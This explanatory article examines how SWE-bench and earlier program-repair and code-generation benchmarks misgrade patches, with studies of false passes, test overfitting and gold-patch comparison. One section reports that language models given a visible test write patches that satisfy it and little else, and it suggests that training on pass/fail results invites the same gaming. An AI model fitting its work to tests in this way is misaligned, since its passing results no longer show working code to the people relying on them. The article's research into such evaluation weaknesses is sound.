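# Whether passing hidden tests means a coding agent's patch is correct

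## How a coding agent's patch is graded

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read a software project's files, run commands and change the code. The usual way to measure one is to give it a bug report from a real project, let it write a fix, and run tests on the fix. The agent never sees these tests, so researchers call them hidden tests. A task counts as solved if the fix passes all of them. AI companies publish the solve rate, the share of tasks solved, when they release new models. Some also train models on the same pass-or-fail results. These practices assume that a fix is correct if it passes and incorrect if it fails. Neither assumption is safe, partly because of where the tests come from.

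They come from ordinary work on open-source software. A project keeps its code in a repository, often on GitHub, where anyone can open an issue, which is a ticket that reports a bug, asks a question or suggests an improvement. To address an issue, a developer edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch (a parallel version of the code) into another. Other people comment on the changes line by line, and a maintainer, someone who looks after the project, merges them or asks for more work. A patch is the change written out as lines to delete and lines to add.

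A unit test is a short piece of code that calls one part of a program with a chosen input and checks the result, for instance that `add(2, 3)` returns 5. Developers who fix a bug often add a test for it in the same pull request, so that they will notice if the bug comes back.

### One task, step by step

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They split each pull request into a test patch, which contains the changes to test files, and a gold patch, which contains everything else. The gold patch is the fix the developers merged, and it serves as the reference solution. They ran the tests once without the gold patch and once with it. A fail-to-pass test fails the first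 time and passes the second, while a pass-to-pass test passes both times. They discarded candidates that had no fail-to-pass tests.

One task in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Its function `kernS`, which turns text into a formula, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because one line used a variable that did not yet have a value. A user filed an issue with the input and the error message. An agent's attempt at this task goes through six steps:

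1. The benchmark software restores the repository to its state just before the developers' fix.
2. The agent receives this snapshot and the text of the issue. It does not receive the gold patch or the tests.
3. The agent explores the code, edits some files and stops. The difference between the snapshot and the edited copy is its patch.
4. The grading software takes a fresh snapshot, installs the project, adds the developers' test changes and applies the agent's patch. If the patch does not fit the files, even after an automatic repair of its formatting, the attempt scores zero.
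5. The software runs the test files named in the test patch and logs a pass or a fail for each test. In this task the new test asserts that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`.
6. The software compares the log with the two lists of tests. Every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test has to pass, and a test missing from the log counts as a failure. There is no partial credit.

The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. Only 40% of tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests, so in most tasks a single test (which may contain several checks) determines whether the bug counts as fixed. The pass-to-pass tests all come from the few files that the pull request changed. The benchmark does not run the rest of the project's tests, as Wang, Pradel and Liu pointed out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025). A patch can therefore break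 a distant part of the code, fail one of the project's existing tests, and still count as a solution.

### Why a test for one fix can misjudge another

When Jimenez and colleagues validated a task, they ran its tests on exactly two versions of the code, one from before the developers' own fix (the gold patch) and one from after it. This shows that the tests distinguish the bug from that fix. It doesn't show whether they give the right result on any other version, which is what nearly every agent's patch produces.

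The developers only needed their tests to check a particular fix, which the pull request's reviewers could also read. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* traces overly strict tests to this origin: they were "written to validate a specific change". When such tests are used to grade other patches, they can pass an incorrect patch because they try only a few inputs and the patch may be wrong on others. They can also fail a correct patch if they depend on some detail of the gold patch that nobody could work out from the issue, such as the wording of an error message.

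An invented example has room for both errors. A web shop has a function `price`, and `price(5)` prints `5`. An issue asks for prices in euros and cents. The developers' fix prints `€5.00`, and they add a test for exactly that output. An older test checks that `price(0)` prints `free`. Four agents each submit a patch:

| | Hidden tests pass | Hidden tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Patch is right** | Correct pass: it formats every price with two decimals, so `price(5)` prints `€5.00` | **False fail**: it prints `5.00 EUR`, which is also euros and cents |
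| **Patch is wrong** | **False pass**: it glues `€` to the front and `.00` to the end, so `price(5)` prints `€5.00` but `price(5.5)` prints `€5.5.00` | Correct fail: it prints `€0.00` where the shop still wants `free` |

A false pass is a wrong patch that the tests accept, and a false fail is a correct patch that they reject. Many papers call these "false positives" and "false negatives". A plausible patch is one that passes the tests that grade it, whether or not it is correct, a term that Wang and colleagues take from older research on automatic program repair. Both patches in the left-hand column are plausible, and someone who has only the test results cannot tell them apart.

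Real tasks contain both errors. SymPy has a class for points in the plane, `Point2D`, that rejects imaginary coordinates. With the library's automatic evaluation switched off, it also rejected ordinary coordinates, because the function that extracts the imaginary part then always returned a value that Python treats as true. The gold patch checks whether the imaginary part is nonzero. An agent called CodeStory instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This fixed the problem reported in the issue but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates. The patch passed the hidden tests. Wang and colleagues exposed the error with a new test that tries to create such a point.

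The opposite case comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a setting named `copy` had no effect in one of its text-processing tools, and asked whether they had missed something. An agent might reasonably make the setting work, but the developers had decided to retire it. Their test passes only if the patch gives a deprecation warning with the exact wording they chose in the pull request discussion, which the agent cannot read. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible to solve with the information the agent is given.

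### Three meanings of "correct"

Counting false passes requires a way to decide which patches are correct without relying on the hidden tests. The studies have used three methods.

In the most literal sense, a patch is correct if it does what the issue asks and breaks nothing that worked before. The two lists of tests are meant to measure this, and OpenAI applies much the same standard when it wants task successes to "reflect complete and valid solutions to the prompt requirements". But issues are often vague, so somebody has to decide what the user was asking for and whether the request covers cases it doesn't mention.

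A researcher can avoid some of that interpretation by checking whether the patch behaves like the gold patch. This check is well suited to automation, since a program can run both versions on many inputs and look for differences. But the gold patch is only one of several possible solutions, and the issue may not specify what should happen where the two differ. Wang and colleagues, who built a tool for such comparisons, therefore call a patch that differs "suspicious" and count it as wrong only if manual inspection finds that it violates the expected behaviour. Finding no difference doesn't prove that the two patches always behave the same either, because the search covers only the inputs it tries.

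The most demanding standard is that a maintainer would merge the patch. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects review agents' patches as if they were ordinary pull requests. When the maintainers requested changes, they could give as the main reason that the patch failed in its core function, broke other code or was of poor quality. Tests of behaviour cannot detect that last problem. Jimenez and colleagues had cautioned in 2023 that tests alone were not enough because model-written code was often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than human code. A maintainer's verdict is probably the closest of the three standards to what a project wants from a contributor, but it is partly a matter of taste, and METR treats it as a noisy measurement.

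The web shop example shows how the standards for correctness can disagree. Suppose the patch in the "correct pass" cell prints a refund, `price(-3)`, as `€-3.00`, while the gold patch prints `-€3.00`. The issue did not mention refunds, so the patch does what the issue asked even though it behaves differently from the gold patch. A maintainer might merge it or might ask for the minus sign to be moved. Now suppose another patch matches the gold patch's output on every input, including refunds, but uses sixty lines of hand-written digit handling where Python needs one. It does what the issue asked and behaves like the gold patch, but most maintainers would send it back. A published rate of false passes therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition of "correct" was used.

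### How OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI uses SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for tracking dangerous capabilities in its models. In 2024 it suspected that the benchmark was underrating the models, because some tasks seemed impossible for reasons unrelated to programming skill. OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators to remove those tasks and released the result as SWE-bench Verified that August.

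Ninety-three software developers with experience in Python reviewed 1,699 tasks, a random sample of the original 2,294. Each developer first had to pass an entry test, for which OpenAI's engineers had labelled 50 tasks by hand. Three developers separately reviewed each task, grading from 0 to 3 how badly the issue was underspecified and how far the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. The worst of the three grades counted, so a 2 or 3 from one reviewer on either criterion was enough to remove a task.

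OpenAI conceded that this filter was probably overzealous. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for a vague issue and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Including tasks with other serious problems, the filter removed 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so, keeping as many of the longest tasks as it could and drawing the rest at random. The best solve rate of its model GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Some of the rise came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the filter had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

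The remaining tasks are mostly small repairs. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found that nearly half of the tasks come from the web framework Django. They also found that, by the reviewers' estimates, an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the tasks in under an hour.

The filter screened out false fails, though OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) later reported that many had survived it. There was no comparable screen for false passes. The section on tests in OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, the form that the reviewers filled in, is headed "False Negatives", and its one graded question is whether "all reasonable solutions to the issue should pass the tests". The harshest grade covers tests that are "too narrow/broad", and a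 reviewer could have taken "broad" to include tests that accept incorrect solutions, but the surrounding text is all about good solutions that fail.

Reviewers could report tests that accept bad solutions only under a catch-all question near the end of the form, about whether the task had any other major issue. OpenAI's announcement gives easily gamed tests as an example of such an issue, but the form does not. A reviewer who happened to notice a weak test could therefore get the task removed, but nobody had instructions to look for one. Brand and Denain write that the reviewers assessed the "robustness" of the tests, which overstates what reviewers had to check, at least if robustness includes catching wrong patches.

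The reviewer of the `kernS` task gave its tests a 0, the best grade, and explained that the new check used exactly the input from the issue and would cover all possible solutions. That is a fair answer to the question on the form, because any real fix will handle that input. But a patch that handled that input and still crashed on similar ones would also pass the new check. The filter may even have favoured such narrow tests, because a test that checks very little will seldom reject a good patch.

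## The same problem in earlier program repair and code generation

Researchers have known since 2015 how many wrong patches weak tests can let through. They learned it from automatic program repair, a field that tried to fix bugs by machine well before language models could write useful code. Even so, OpenAI's reviewers checked SWE-bench in 2024 without instructions to look for weak tests.

### Searching for any patch that passes

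GenProg was the best-known repair tool. In 2012 Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, ran it on 105 defects from eight open-source C programs, including the PHP and Python interpreters and the image library libtiff. They collected the defects much as Jimenez and colleagues later did for SWE-bench, by searching each project's history for a version that passed tests an earlier version had failed. They called the tests that went from fail to pass "negative" and those that passed in both versions "positive". SWE-bench calls them fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. Unlike agents on SWE-bench, GenProg had all of these tests from the start, and it had no other description of the bug.

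GenProg begins with 40 random patches. Each deletes a statement, inserts a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, or replaces a statement with such a copy. The edits fall mostly on statements that only the negative tests execute. GenProg scores each patch by the tests it passes, counting negative tests double. It then recombines and alters the better patches and scores the results, for up to ten rounds. It stops at the first patch that passes every test.

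By this measure GenProg repaired 55 of the 105 defects, at an average cost of $7.32. Le Goues and colleagues compared in detail two of the patches with the developers' fixes and judged them functionally equivalent. They also wrote that they had not inspected every patch by hand, and that developers would have to validate the patches the tool proposed.

Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) inspected the published patches of GenProg and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, they reran the tests and judged whether each patch that passed was correct.

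| | Defects reported fixed | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 414 | 110 | 5 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 120 | 44 | 4 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 54 | 27 | 3 | 3 |

Most of the patches had not actually passed their tests. In libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error and did not check the image it produced. PHP's test script was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched interpreter, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success.

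Those are bugs in the grading software, and fixing them is routine. The more serious result is that 105 of the 110 GenProg patches that did pass were wrong. These verdicts are hard to dispute because Qi and colleagues wrote a test that exposes the error in each wrong patch, and their judgements agreed with a comparison against the developers' own fixes.

### How deleting code could pass

Of the 110 plausible GenProg patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion. They removed a statement or a block, or inserted a `return` or `exit` that skipped the code after it. Deletion is sometimes the right fix. In one Python bug, the developers removed 17 lines of special date handling, and GenProg removed the same lines. But deletion usually passed because the tests covered too little. Typically, the defect was in a feature that only one test used, so removing the feature eliminated the failure without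 breaking any other test.

In one case, the libtiff library had a check against integer overflow, which attackers can exploit. Overflow happens when a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. The developers had written the check incorrectly, so it rejected some valid input. One test supplied such input, but no test supplied the dangerous input the check was meant to stop. The generated patches removed the check, which made the failing test pass but reopened an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the machine.

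Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for 3, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for 2. Since a tool that cannot add logic did at least as well as GenProg, the number of passing patches is very weak evidence of the ability to repair programs.

Stronger tests eliminated the false passes, but they did not lead GenProg to any correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added their new tests and reran GenProg on each defect for which it had produced a wrong patch. It found 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added tests that ruled those out too, GenProg found no patches. One likely reason is that GenProg could not construct the correct patches, since it only rearranges statements the program already contains. Another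 is that most defects had only one negative test, so a nearly correct patch scored no better than no patch, and the scores could not guide the search toward a correct one.

Newer tools could construct more of the correct patches, but these were still rare among the candidates. Long and Rinard's *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) studied two such tools and found that the set of patches a tool could produce typically contained at most one correct patch per defect. Wrong patches that passed every test typically outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. At that ratio, a tool that accepts the first passing patch will usually accept a wrong one.

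### Grading with tests the tool had not used

Also in 2015, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, called the problem overfitting, a term from machine learning. A model overfits if it does well on its training data and badly on new data. Similarly, a patch overfits if it passes the tests used to create it but fails other tests of the same required behaviour.

Measuring this takes two independent test suites for each program, which real projects seldom have, so Smith and colleagues collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs from homework in a first-year course. The instructor had written one suite from the assignment's requirements. The researchers produced the other mainly with KLEE, a tool that analyses a program and generates inputs to exercise its different paths. They aimed to cover every branch of the instructor's solution. Each suite had between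 six and ten tests per program.

GenProg and RSRepair were given the instructor's tests, and the generated tests were held out for grading. For both tools, the median patch passed all of the instructor's tests and 75% of the generated ones. Because this is a share of tests, it doesn't show how many patches were entirely correct. Patches did worse when the tools had only part of the instructor's suite. When a program already passed most of its tests, as a mature project with one known bug does, the tools were at least as likely to break behaviour the held-out tests checked as to repair it.

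GenProg's patch for a student's function `med`, which should return the median of three numbers, is an example of overfitting. The student's version returned nothing for `med(2, 0, 1)`. Using six generated tests, GenProg produced a patch that returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. The patched program passes all six tests, because `med(2, 0, 1)` is the only one whose second number is smaller than its first, and its third number happens to be the median. But `med(6, 2, 8)` now returns 8, where the student's version correctly returned 6. The patched program passes five of the instructor's seven tests, one fewer than the student's version.

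The students' own fixes did not do significantly better than the tools' on the generated tests. The students never saw the instructor's tests, and after each submission they learned only how many tests had run and how many had passed. Smith and colleagues call the students' failures on the generated tests overfitting too, but some students may have just forgotten a case, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

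The instructor's versions of the programs were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the 75% figure may not hold for large programs. In 2018 Le, Thung and colleagues found that overfitting is not limited to random search. It also occurs in semantics-based repair, where a tool analyses the program's behaviour and synthesises a patch to match.

### More tests for functions written by language models

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) extended the question to language models in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, which examined HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 small Python tasks. A model receives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and writes the rest. The benchmark then runs an average of 9.6 tests per task. The model does not search for code that passes the tests, so a wrong function that passes has not been fitted to them as GenProg's patches were.

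One function written by ChatGPT was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It sorted them but then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order in Python. The elements still came out sorted for the few inputs in HumanEval, but not when both lists were `[6, 8, 1]`.

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to find such errors automatically. New inputs are easy to invent, and HumanEval has a reference solution for each task that gives the correct outputs. EvalPlus shows ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing inputs and asks for difficult new ones, which yields about 30 per task. It then makes small changes to these inputs according to their type, such as adding or subtracting 1 from a number, dropping or repeating an item in a list, or cutting or repeating part of a string. Some of the results are invalid for the task, such as a negative length,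 so Liu and colleagues wrote conditions by hand for 83 of the tasks to filter them out. EvalPlus runs the model's function and the reference solution on each remaining input and compares the outputs. This raised the average to 764 tests per task, about 80 times as many as before.

The scores below are the percentage of tasks solved with one attempt each:

| | Original tests | With added tests |
|---|---|---|
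| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |

About one in seven of GPT-4's passing solutions was therefore wrong. Errors were also more common for some models than for others. The two openly available CodeLlama models had scored level with ChatGPT or below it, but both scored higher than ChatGPT on the larger set of tests. Weak tests can therefore rank models in the wrong order as well as inflate all their scores.

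The choice of tests mattered more than the number. When Liu and colleagues cut the suite to about 16 tests per task, GPT-4 still scored only 78.0. They tried several ways of choosing tests. GPT-4 scored 86.0, close to its original score, on tests picked to execute every branch of the reference solution, but only 78.7 on tests picked because they had caught wrong answers from other models. Running a line of code often isn't enough to reveal what is wrong with it, and models tend to fail on the same inputs.

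EvalPlus depends on correct reference solutions, but 18 of the 164 were wrong. One was meant to check dates but rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. Liu and colleagues had to rewrite the reference solutions before they could trust the comparison. Any method that treats SWE-bench's gold patches as the standard also inherits their mistakes.

### What carries over to coding agents

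A small set of tests can accept many wrong programs, whether a person or a tool wrote them, and this also applies to coding agents. The 95% error rate among GenProg's passing patches doesn't carry over, because GenProg kept trying patches until one passed the tests, which favored patches with errors the tests missed. The main difference, which Martinez and Franch (2026) point to in *What's in a Benchmark?*, is that SWE-bench gives the agent no tests that expose the bug, so the agent can't tune its patch to them.

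The word "overfitting" is still used, however. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) applies it to any incorrect patch that passes the available tests because they are weak. Smith and colleagues used it for a process that leads to such patches. When an agent works without the hidden tests, its incorrect patches need a different explanation.

In the simplest kind of failure, as with ChatGPT's sorted list, the agent and the tests overlook the same case. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found an example in a Django task while strengthening SWE-bench's tests. The patch has to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. Twenty-five patches did not convert other kinds of password to text, but all passed because the original test used a password that was already text.

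An agent also has some information about the hidden tests. The issue often contains a failing example, and developers often reuse it in their test, as they did with the `kernS` bug in SymPy. When they do, an agent that revises its patch until the example succeeds is working towards the hidden test without having seen it. Many of the pass-to-pass tests are already in the repository, where the agent can run them, though it doesn't know which ones will count.

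Many agents write their own tests from the issue, and they can overfit these tests directly. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each issue, they had one system write a patch and another write a test. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, the share was 33.0%. They then let Claude revise the patch or the test in the 220 cases where the patch had failed the generated test. Another 22 patches then passed their generated tests, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests.

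The hidden tests caught these failures, so they are not false passes. Ahmed and colleagues treated the hidden tests as the truth, so they could not count patches that overfit the generated test and also passed the hidden ones. Their study does show that language models given a visible test will produce patches that satisfy it and little else, much as GenProg did. When they also revealed the developers' new tests, 5.8% of the Claude patches and 11.3% of the GPT-4o patches that passed those tests broke existing behaviour that other tests covered. Training on hidden-test results may give a model some of the same opportunity to overfit without showing it the tests, since the model learns which attempts passed, as the students did.

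## Comparing passing patches with the developers' own fix

Researchers usually start counting false passes by comparing passing patches with the gold patch. For *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) read 251 patches that had passed on the original SWE-bench and compared each with the developers' pull request. They found a problem in 160. SWE-agent, an early open-source coding agent, had written all 251 patches using OpenAI's GPT-4.

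| Finding | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The issue or its comments gave the solution away | 82 | 32.7% |
| The fix is incorrect | 32 | 12.7% |
| The fix is incomplete | 37 | 14.7% |
| The patch changes different files from the gold patch | 9 | 3.6% |
| No problem found | 91 | 36.3% |

The 82 leaked solutions are correct patches if the agent copied a correct fix from the issue, though they raise doubt about whether the task measured any skill. The nine patches in different files are weak evidence of false passes, because developers can often fix a bug in more than one place. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 39 sources, cites an older set of 177 patches judged correct. Of these, 45 differed in their text from the developers' patches, and some changed other parts of the code. Without these two groups, 69 of the 251 patches, or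 27.5%, count as false passes.

The paper gives two corrected solve rates, 3.97% in the abstract and 5.49% in the text, against an original 12.47%. Both fit the same counts. SWE-agent passed 286 of the 2,294 tasks, so 35 passing patches fall outside the 251. The lower rate counts only the 91 sound patches, which treats those 35 as failures. The higher rate subtracts the other 160 of the 251 from the 286, which treats the 35 as successes. Subtracting only the 69 wrong or incomplete patches gives about 9.5%, so weak tests explain less than half of the drop.

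Aleithan and colleagues studied one agent on the unfiltered benchmark, where many issues are vague, and judged its patches by reading them. A March 2025 study by Wang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified and looked for tests that would expose errors in the patches. It covered all 877 passing patches from CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, three agents that had published their code or a technical report. Each agent contributed at most one patch for each of the 500 tasks.

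### Running the tests that the benchmark leaves out

Wang and colleagues first ran every test file in each project, once with the agent's patch and once with the gold patch. This included the test files that SWE-bench skips because the pull request didn't change them. They flagged an agent's patch if it failed any test that the gold patch passed. They then ran each of those tests another 20 times on the gold patch to exclude flaky tests, which pass or fail at random. They also ignored tests of coding style, such as one that checks for stray spaces at the ends of lines.

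| Agent | Passing patches | Fail another developer test | Published solve rate | Corrected solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 53.0% | 49.2% |

68 patches (7.8%) failed, and the solve rates fell by an average of 4.5 points. One of the 68 was CodeStory's patch for a Django task about session data, the information a website keeps about a visitor between page loads. The task was to make Django use an older encoding when a certain setting was on. The patch passed the tests in the files the pull request had changed. It failed a test, in another file, of Django's function for decoding the old format, apparently because that function could not read what the patch had encoded.

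These test failures are the firmest evidence in the study. The developers wrote the tests for their own purposes and the gold patch passes them, so a failure shows that something is wrong without anyone having to interpret the issue. The agents could also have run these tests before submitting. Wang and colleagues suggest that benchmarks run all developer tests by default, except those that don't concern the program's behavior.

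### How PatchDiff looks for a difference

A patch can pass every test the developers ever wrote and still be wrong. If the gold patch is right, though, a wrong patch must behave differently from it somewhere. Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to find such a place. Given an agent's patch and the gold patch for the same task, it works as follows:

1. It compares the two texts and skips the pair if they differ only in comments.
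2. It runs all the project's test files on both versions of the code and records call traces. A call trace is the chain of functions, each calling the next, that leads from a test to a function that one of the patches changed. The first function in the chain that is not itself test code becomes a target.
3. For each target it gathers the functions in its call traces, as they stood before either patch, and strips the unrelated functions from the surrounding files. What remains shows how the tests use the target and how the target reaches the patched code.
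4. It selects up to ten targets with the shortest chains. For each one it gives a language model the target, both patches, the stripped-down code and a call trace from each version. The prompt asks the model to reason about how the patches affect the target and then to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff collects ten answers per target.
5. If the new tests don't separate the patches and some of them fail on both, it shows the model the results from the gold version and asks for a repair that makes the tests pass there. It tries this twice.
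6. It throws out tests that enter the program through any function other than a target. It runs the rest 20 times on each version and keeps a test that passes all 20 times on one version and fails at least once on the other.

Step 2 targets functions that the developers' own tests call directly, which is meant to keep the differences meaningful. Developers usually have firm expectations about these functions, whereas a difference deep inside the program may not matter to anyone. However, PatchDiff can't target functions that no developer test calls directly, and these are the functions a weak test suite checks least.

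The last filter is rather loose. A test that fails one time in twenty regardless of the patch would survive the 20 repetitions nearly half the time. Wang and colleagues list no such test among the cases they later inspected by hand, so such tests probably had little effect on their numbers.

They also tried Pynguin and CoverUp, two general test generators for Python designed to run as much of the code as possible. Both need a recent version of Python, so the comparison covered only 133 patches. PatchDiff found a difference in 56 of them, and the other tools found none. But Pynguin produced tests for only 3 patches, mostly because it crashed. CoverUp produced tests for 40, because it couldn't set up environments such as Django's databases. The comparison shows that automatic testing is hard to run on real projects, but it shows very little about which approach finds more errors when the tests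 do run.

PatchDiff marked 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%) as suspicious. Of those 260, 215 had passed all the developers' tests, so the two checks mostly catch different patches. PatchDiff flagged only 45 of the 68 patches that failed a developer test and found no difference between the other 23 and the gold patch, which gives a rough idea of how much it misses. It ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model even then, and a stronger model would probably find more.

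### One wrong patch, line by line

The SymPy patch that wrongly allowed imaginary coordinates, sympy-22714, is an example of what PatchDiff can find. SymPy normally simplifies formulas as it goes, so `1 + 1` becomes `2`, but a user can switch this evaluation off. With evaluation off, even the ordinary point (1, 2) caused the error.

The error came from a safety check that began `if any(a.is_number and im(a) for a in coords):`. It raised the error if any coordinate `a` was a number, as opposed to a symbol such as *x*, and had an imaginary part, `im(a)`. With evaluation on, `im(1)` becomes 0, which Python treats as false, so the check raises no error. With evaluation off, SymPy leaves `im(1)` as an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true, so the check treats every number as having an imaginary part.

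The developers replaced `im(a)` with `im(a).is_zero is False`. SymPy can often determine whether an unevaluated expression equals zero. `is_zero` returns `True` or `False` when it can, and `None` otherwise. The code now raises the error only if SymPy determines that the imaginary part is nonzero.

CodeStory kept the faulty line and put `if evaluate:` above it, which skips the check with evaluation off.

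This patch passes because SymPy's test for the issue only checks that creating `Point(1, 2)` with evaluation off doesn't crash. Older tests in the same file do try imaginary coordinates, such as `Point(3, I)`, where `I` is the square root of −1, but only with evaluation on.

| Point | Evaluation | Original code | CodeStory's patch | Gold patch | Do the tests try it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | on | accepts | accepts | accepts | yes |
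| (3, `I`) | on | error | error | error | yes |
| (1, 2) | off | error (the bug) | accepts | accepts | yes |
| (`I`, 1) | off | error | **accepts** | error | no |

PatchDiff's test covers the bottom row. As Wang and colleagues print it, the test only creates `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`. This raises an error with the gold patch but not with CodeStory's patch, so the wrong patch passes the test and the correct one fails it. PatchDiff only detects differences in behavior, and a person has to decide which patch is correct. Before using this test for grading, someone would have to change it to expect the error.

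This case is easy to decide. The original code rejected the point (`I`, 1), and the issue didn't ask for that to change. There is also no reason to think the `evaluate` setting should control the check. According to SymPy's documentation for points, `evaluate` controls whether decimals become fractions, so `Point(0.5, 0.25)` becomes (1/2, 1/4) unless the setting is off.

### What the differences look like

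Most of the other differences are harder to judge. Wang and colleagues sampled 77 of the 260 suspicious patches and split each one and its gold patch into separate behaviour changes. They then matched the changes that concerned the same behaviour and looked for the one that caused the difference.

| Cause of the difference | Patches |
|---|---|
| Both patches change the same behaviour, in different ways | 36 (46.8%) |
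| The agent's patch changes something that the gold patch leaves alone | 21 (27.3%) |
| The two patches have no change in common | 16 (20.8%) |
| The gold patch changes something that the agent's patch leaves alone | 4 (5.2%) |

These agents made extra changes far more often than they left out necessary ones. In 13 of the 21 patches with an extra change, the agent handled more situations, for example by adding a safety check or code for a special input. In one SymPy task, an agent changed a vector-checking function to accept the number 0, which the developers did not do. In the other eight patches, the agent changed the program's logic, such as how it calculates a value.

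Aleithan and colleagues had found the reverse, with incomplete fixes as the largest group of bad patches. The system they studied, SWE-agent with GPT-4, was much weaker and may have left more out. The methods also differ, since a person comparing a patch with the gold patch will notice missing code at once, whereas PatchDiff has to generate a test that depends on the missing code.

When two patches behave differently, the developers' patch can also be the wrong one. In one SymPy task, a function that writes out Python code as text left out the comma that Python needs in a tuple (a fixed list) with one element, as in `(1,)`. LearnByInteract's patch adds the comma only if the tuple has something in it. The developers' patch always adds it. Judging by the code that Wang and colleagues print, this would turn an empty tuple into `(,)`, which isn't valid Python. PatchDiff lists the agent's patch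 as suspicious even though it handles this case correctly.

### Deciding which differences are errors

The study's first author judged all 77 patches, using the issue, the agent's patch, the developers' patch, the developers' tests and the generated tests, and discussed unclear cases with a second author. A patch counted as correct if it did what the issue asked without introducing errors. Of the 77, 22 (28.6%) were certainly incorrect and 4 were certainly correct. The authors could not tell whether the remaining 51 were correct.

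Half of the 22 incorrect patches fixed the reported bug but broke something else, as CodeStory's did with imaginary points. Another six were partial fixes. One of these was LearnByInteract's patch for a scikit-learn clustering function that crashed if the user gave a minimum cluster setting as a fraction between 0 and 1. The patch repaired only some of the affected lines, so certain fractions still caused a crash, with a different error message. Three patches contained an unrelated change, such as a repeated line in a Django patch that added every item to a list twice. The last two were plain mistakes. One tried to catch a type of error that the file had never defined, which went unnoticed because no test reached that line.

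Two of the four correct patches differed from the gold patch only because the developers had included changes that weren't part of the fix. For the other two, PatchDiff had used inputs that the function was never meant to accept. A program may do anything with such inputs, so a difference there isn't evidence of an error.

Whether the 51 undecided patches are correct depends on details that the issues leave open. In one task from the plotting library matplotlib, for example, users couldn't save a figure with pickle, Python's tool for storing objects, because the figure held a reference to its canvas, which draws it on screen. CodeStory's patch drops the canvas when the figure is saved and leaves it empty after loading. The developers' patch looks up the canvas whenever it is needed, so it remains available after loading. Wang and colleagues call CodeStory's approach common practice, and the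 issue doesn't specify what should happen to the canvas. A matplotlib maintainer might well have a firm opinion, but the judges could consult only the repository and the benchmark.

Older experiments suggest that both tests and human judges make mistakes when assessing patches. Wu and colleagues recount one that used generated tests to compare patches with the developers' versions for bugs in Defects4J, a collection from Java projects. Among 257 patches that people had labelled correct, the tests found 16 that behaved differently from the developers' versions. Closer inspection showed that ten of the 16 had been mislabelled and the other six were false alarms. In another experiment, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. The SWE-bench verdicts come mainly from one person who was not a maintainer of the projects, so a different judge would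 probably have put some patches in different groups.

### From 22 patches to an estimate for all of them

Wang and colleagues estimate that about 97 of the 877 patches that passed, or 11%, are wrong. They get about 74 of these by assuming that 28.6% of all 260 suspicious patches are wrong, as in the sample. The other 23 are patches that failed a developer test but that PatchDiff did not flag.

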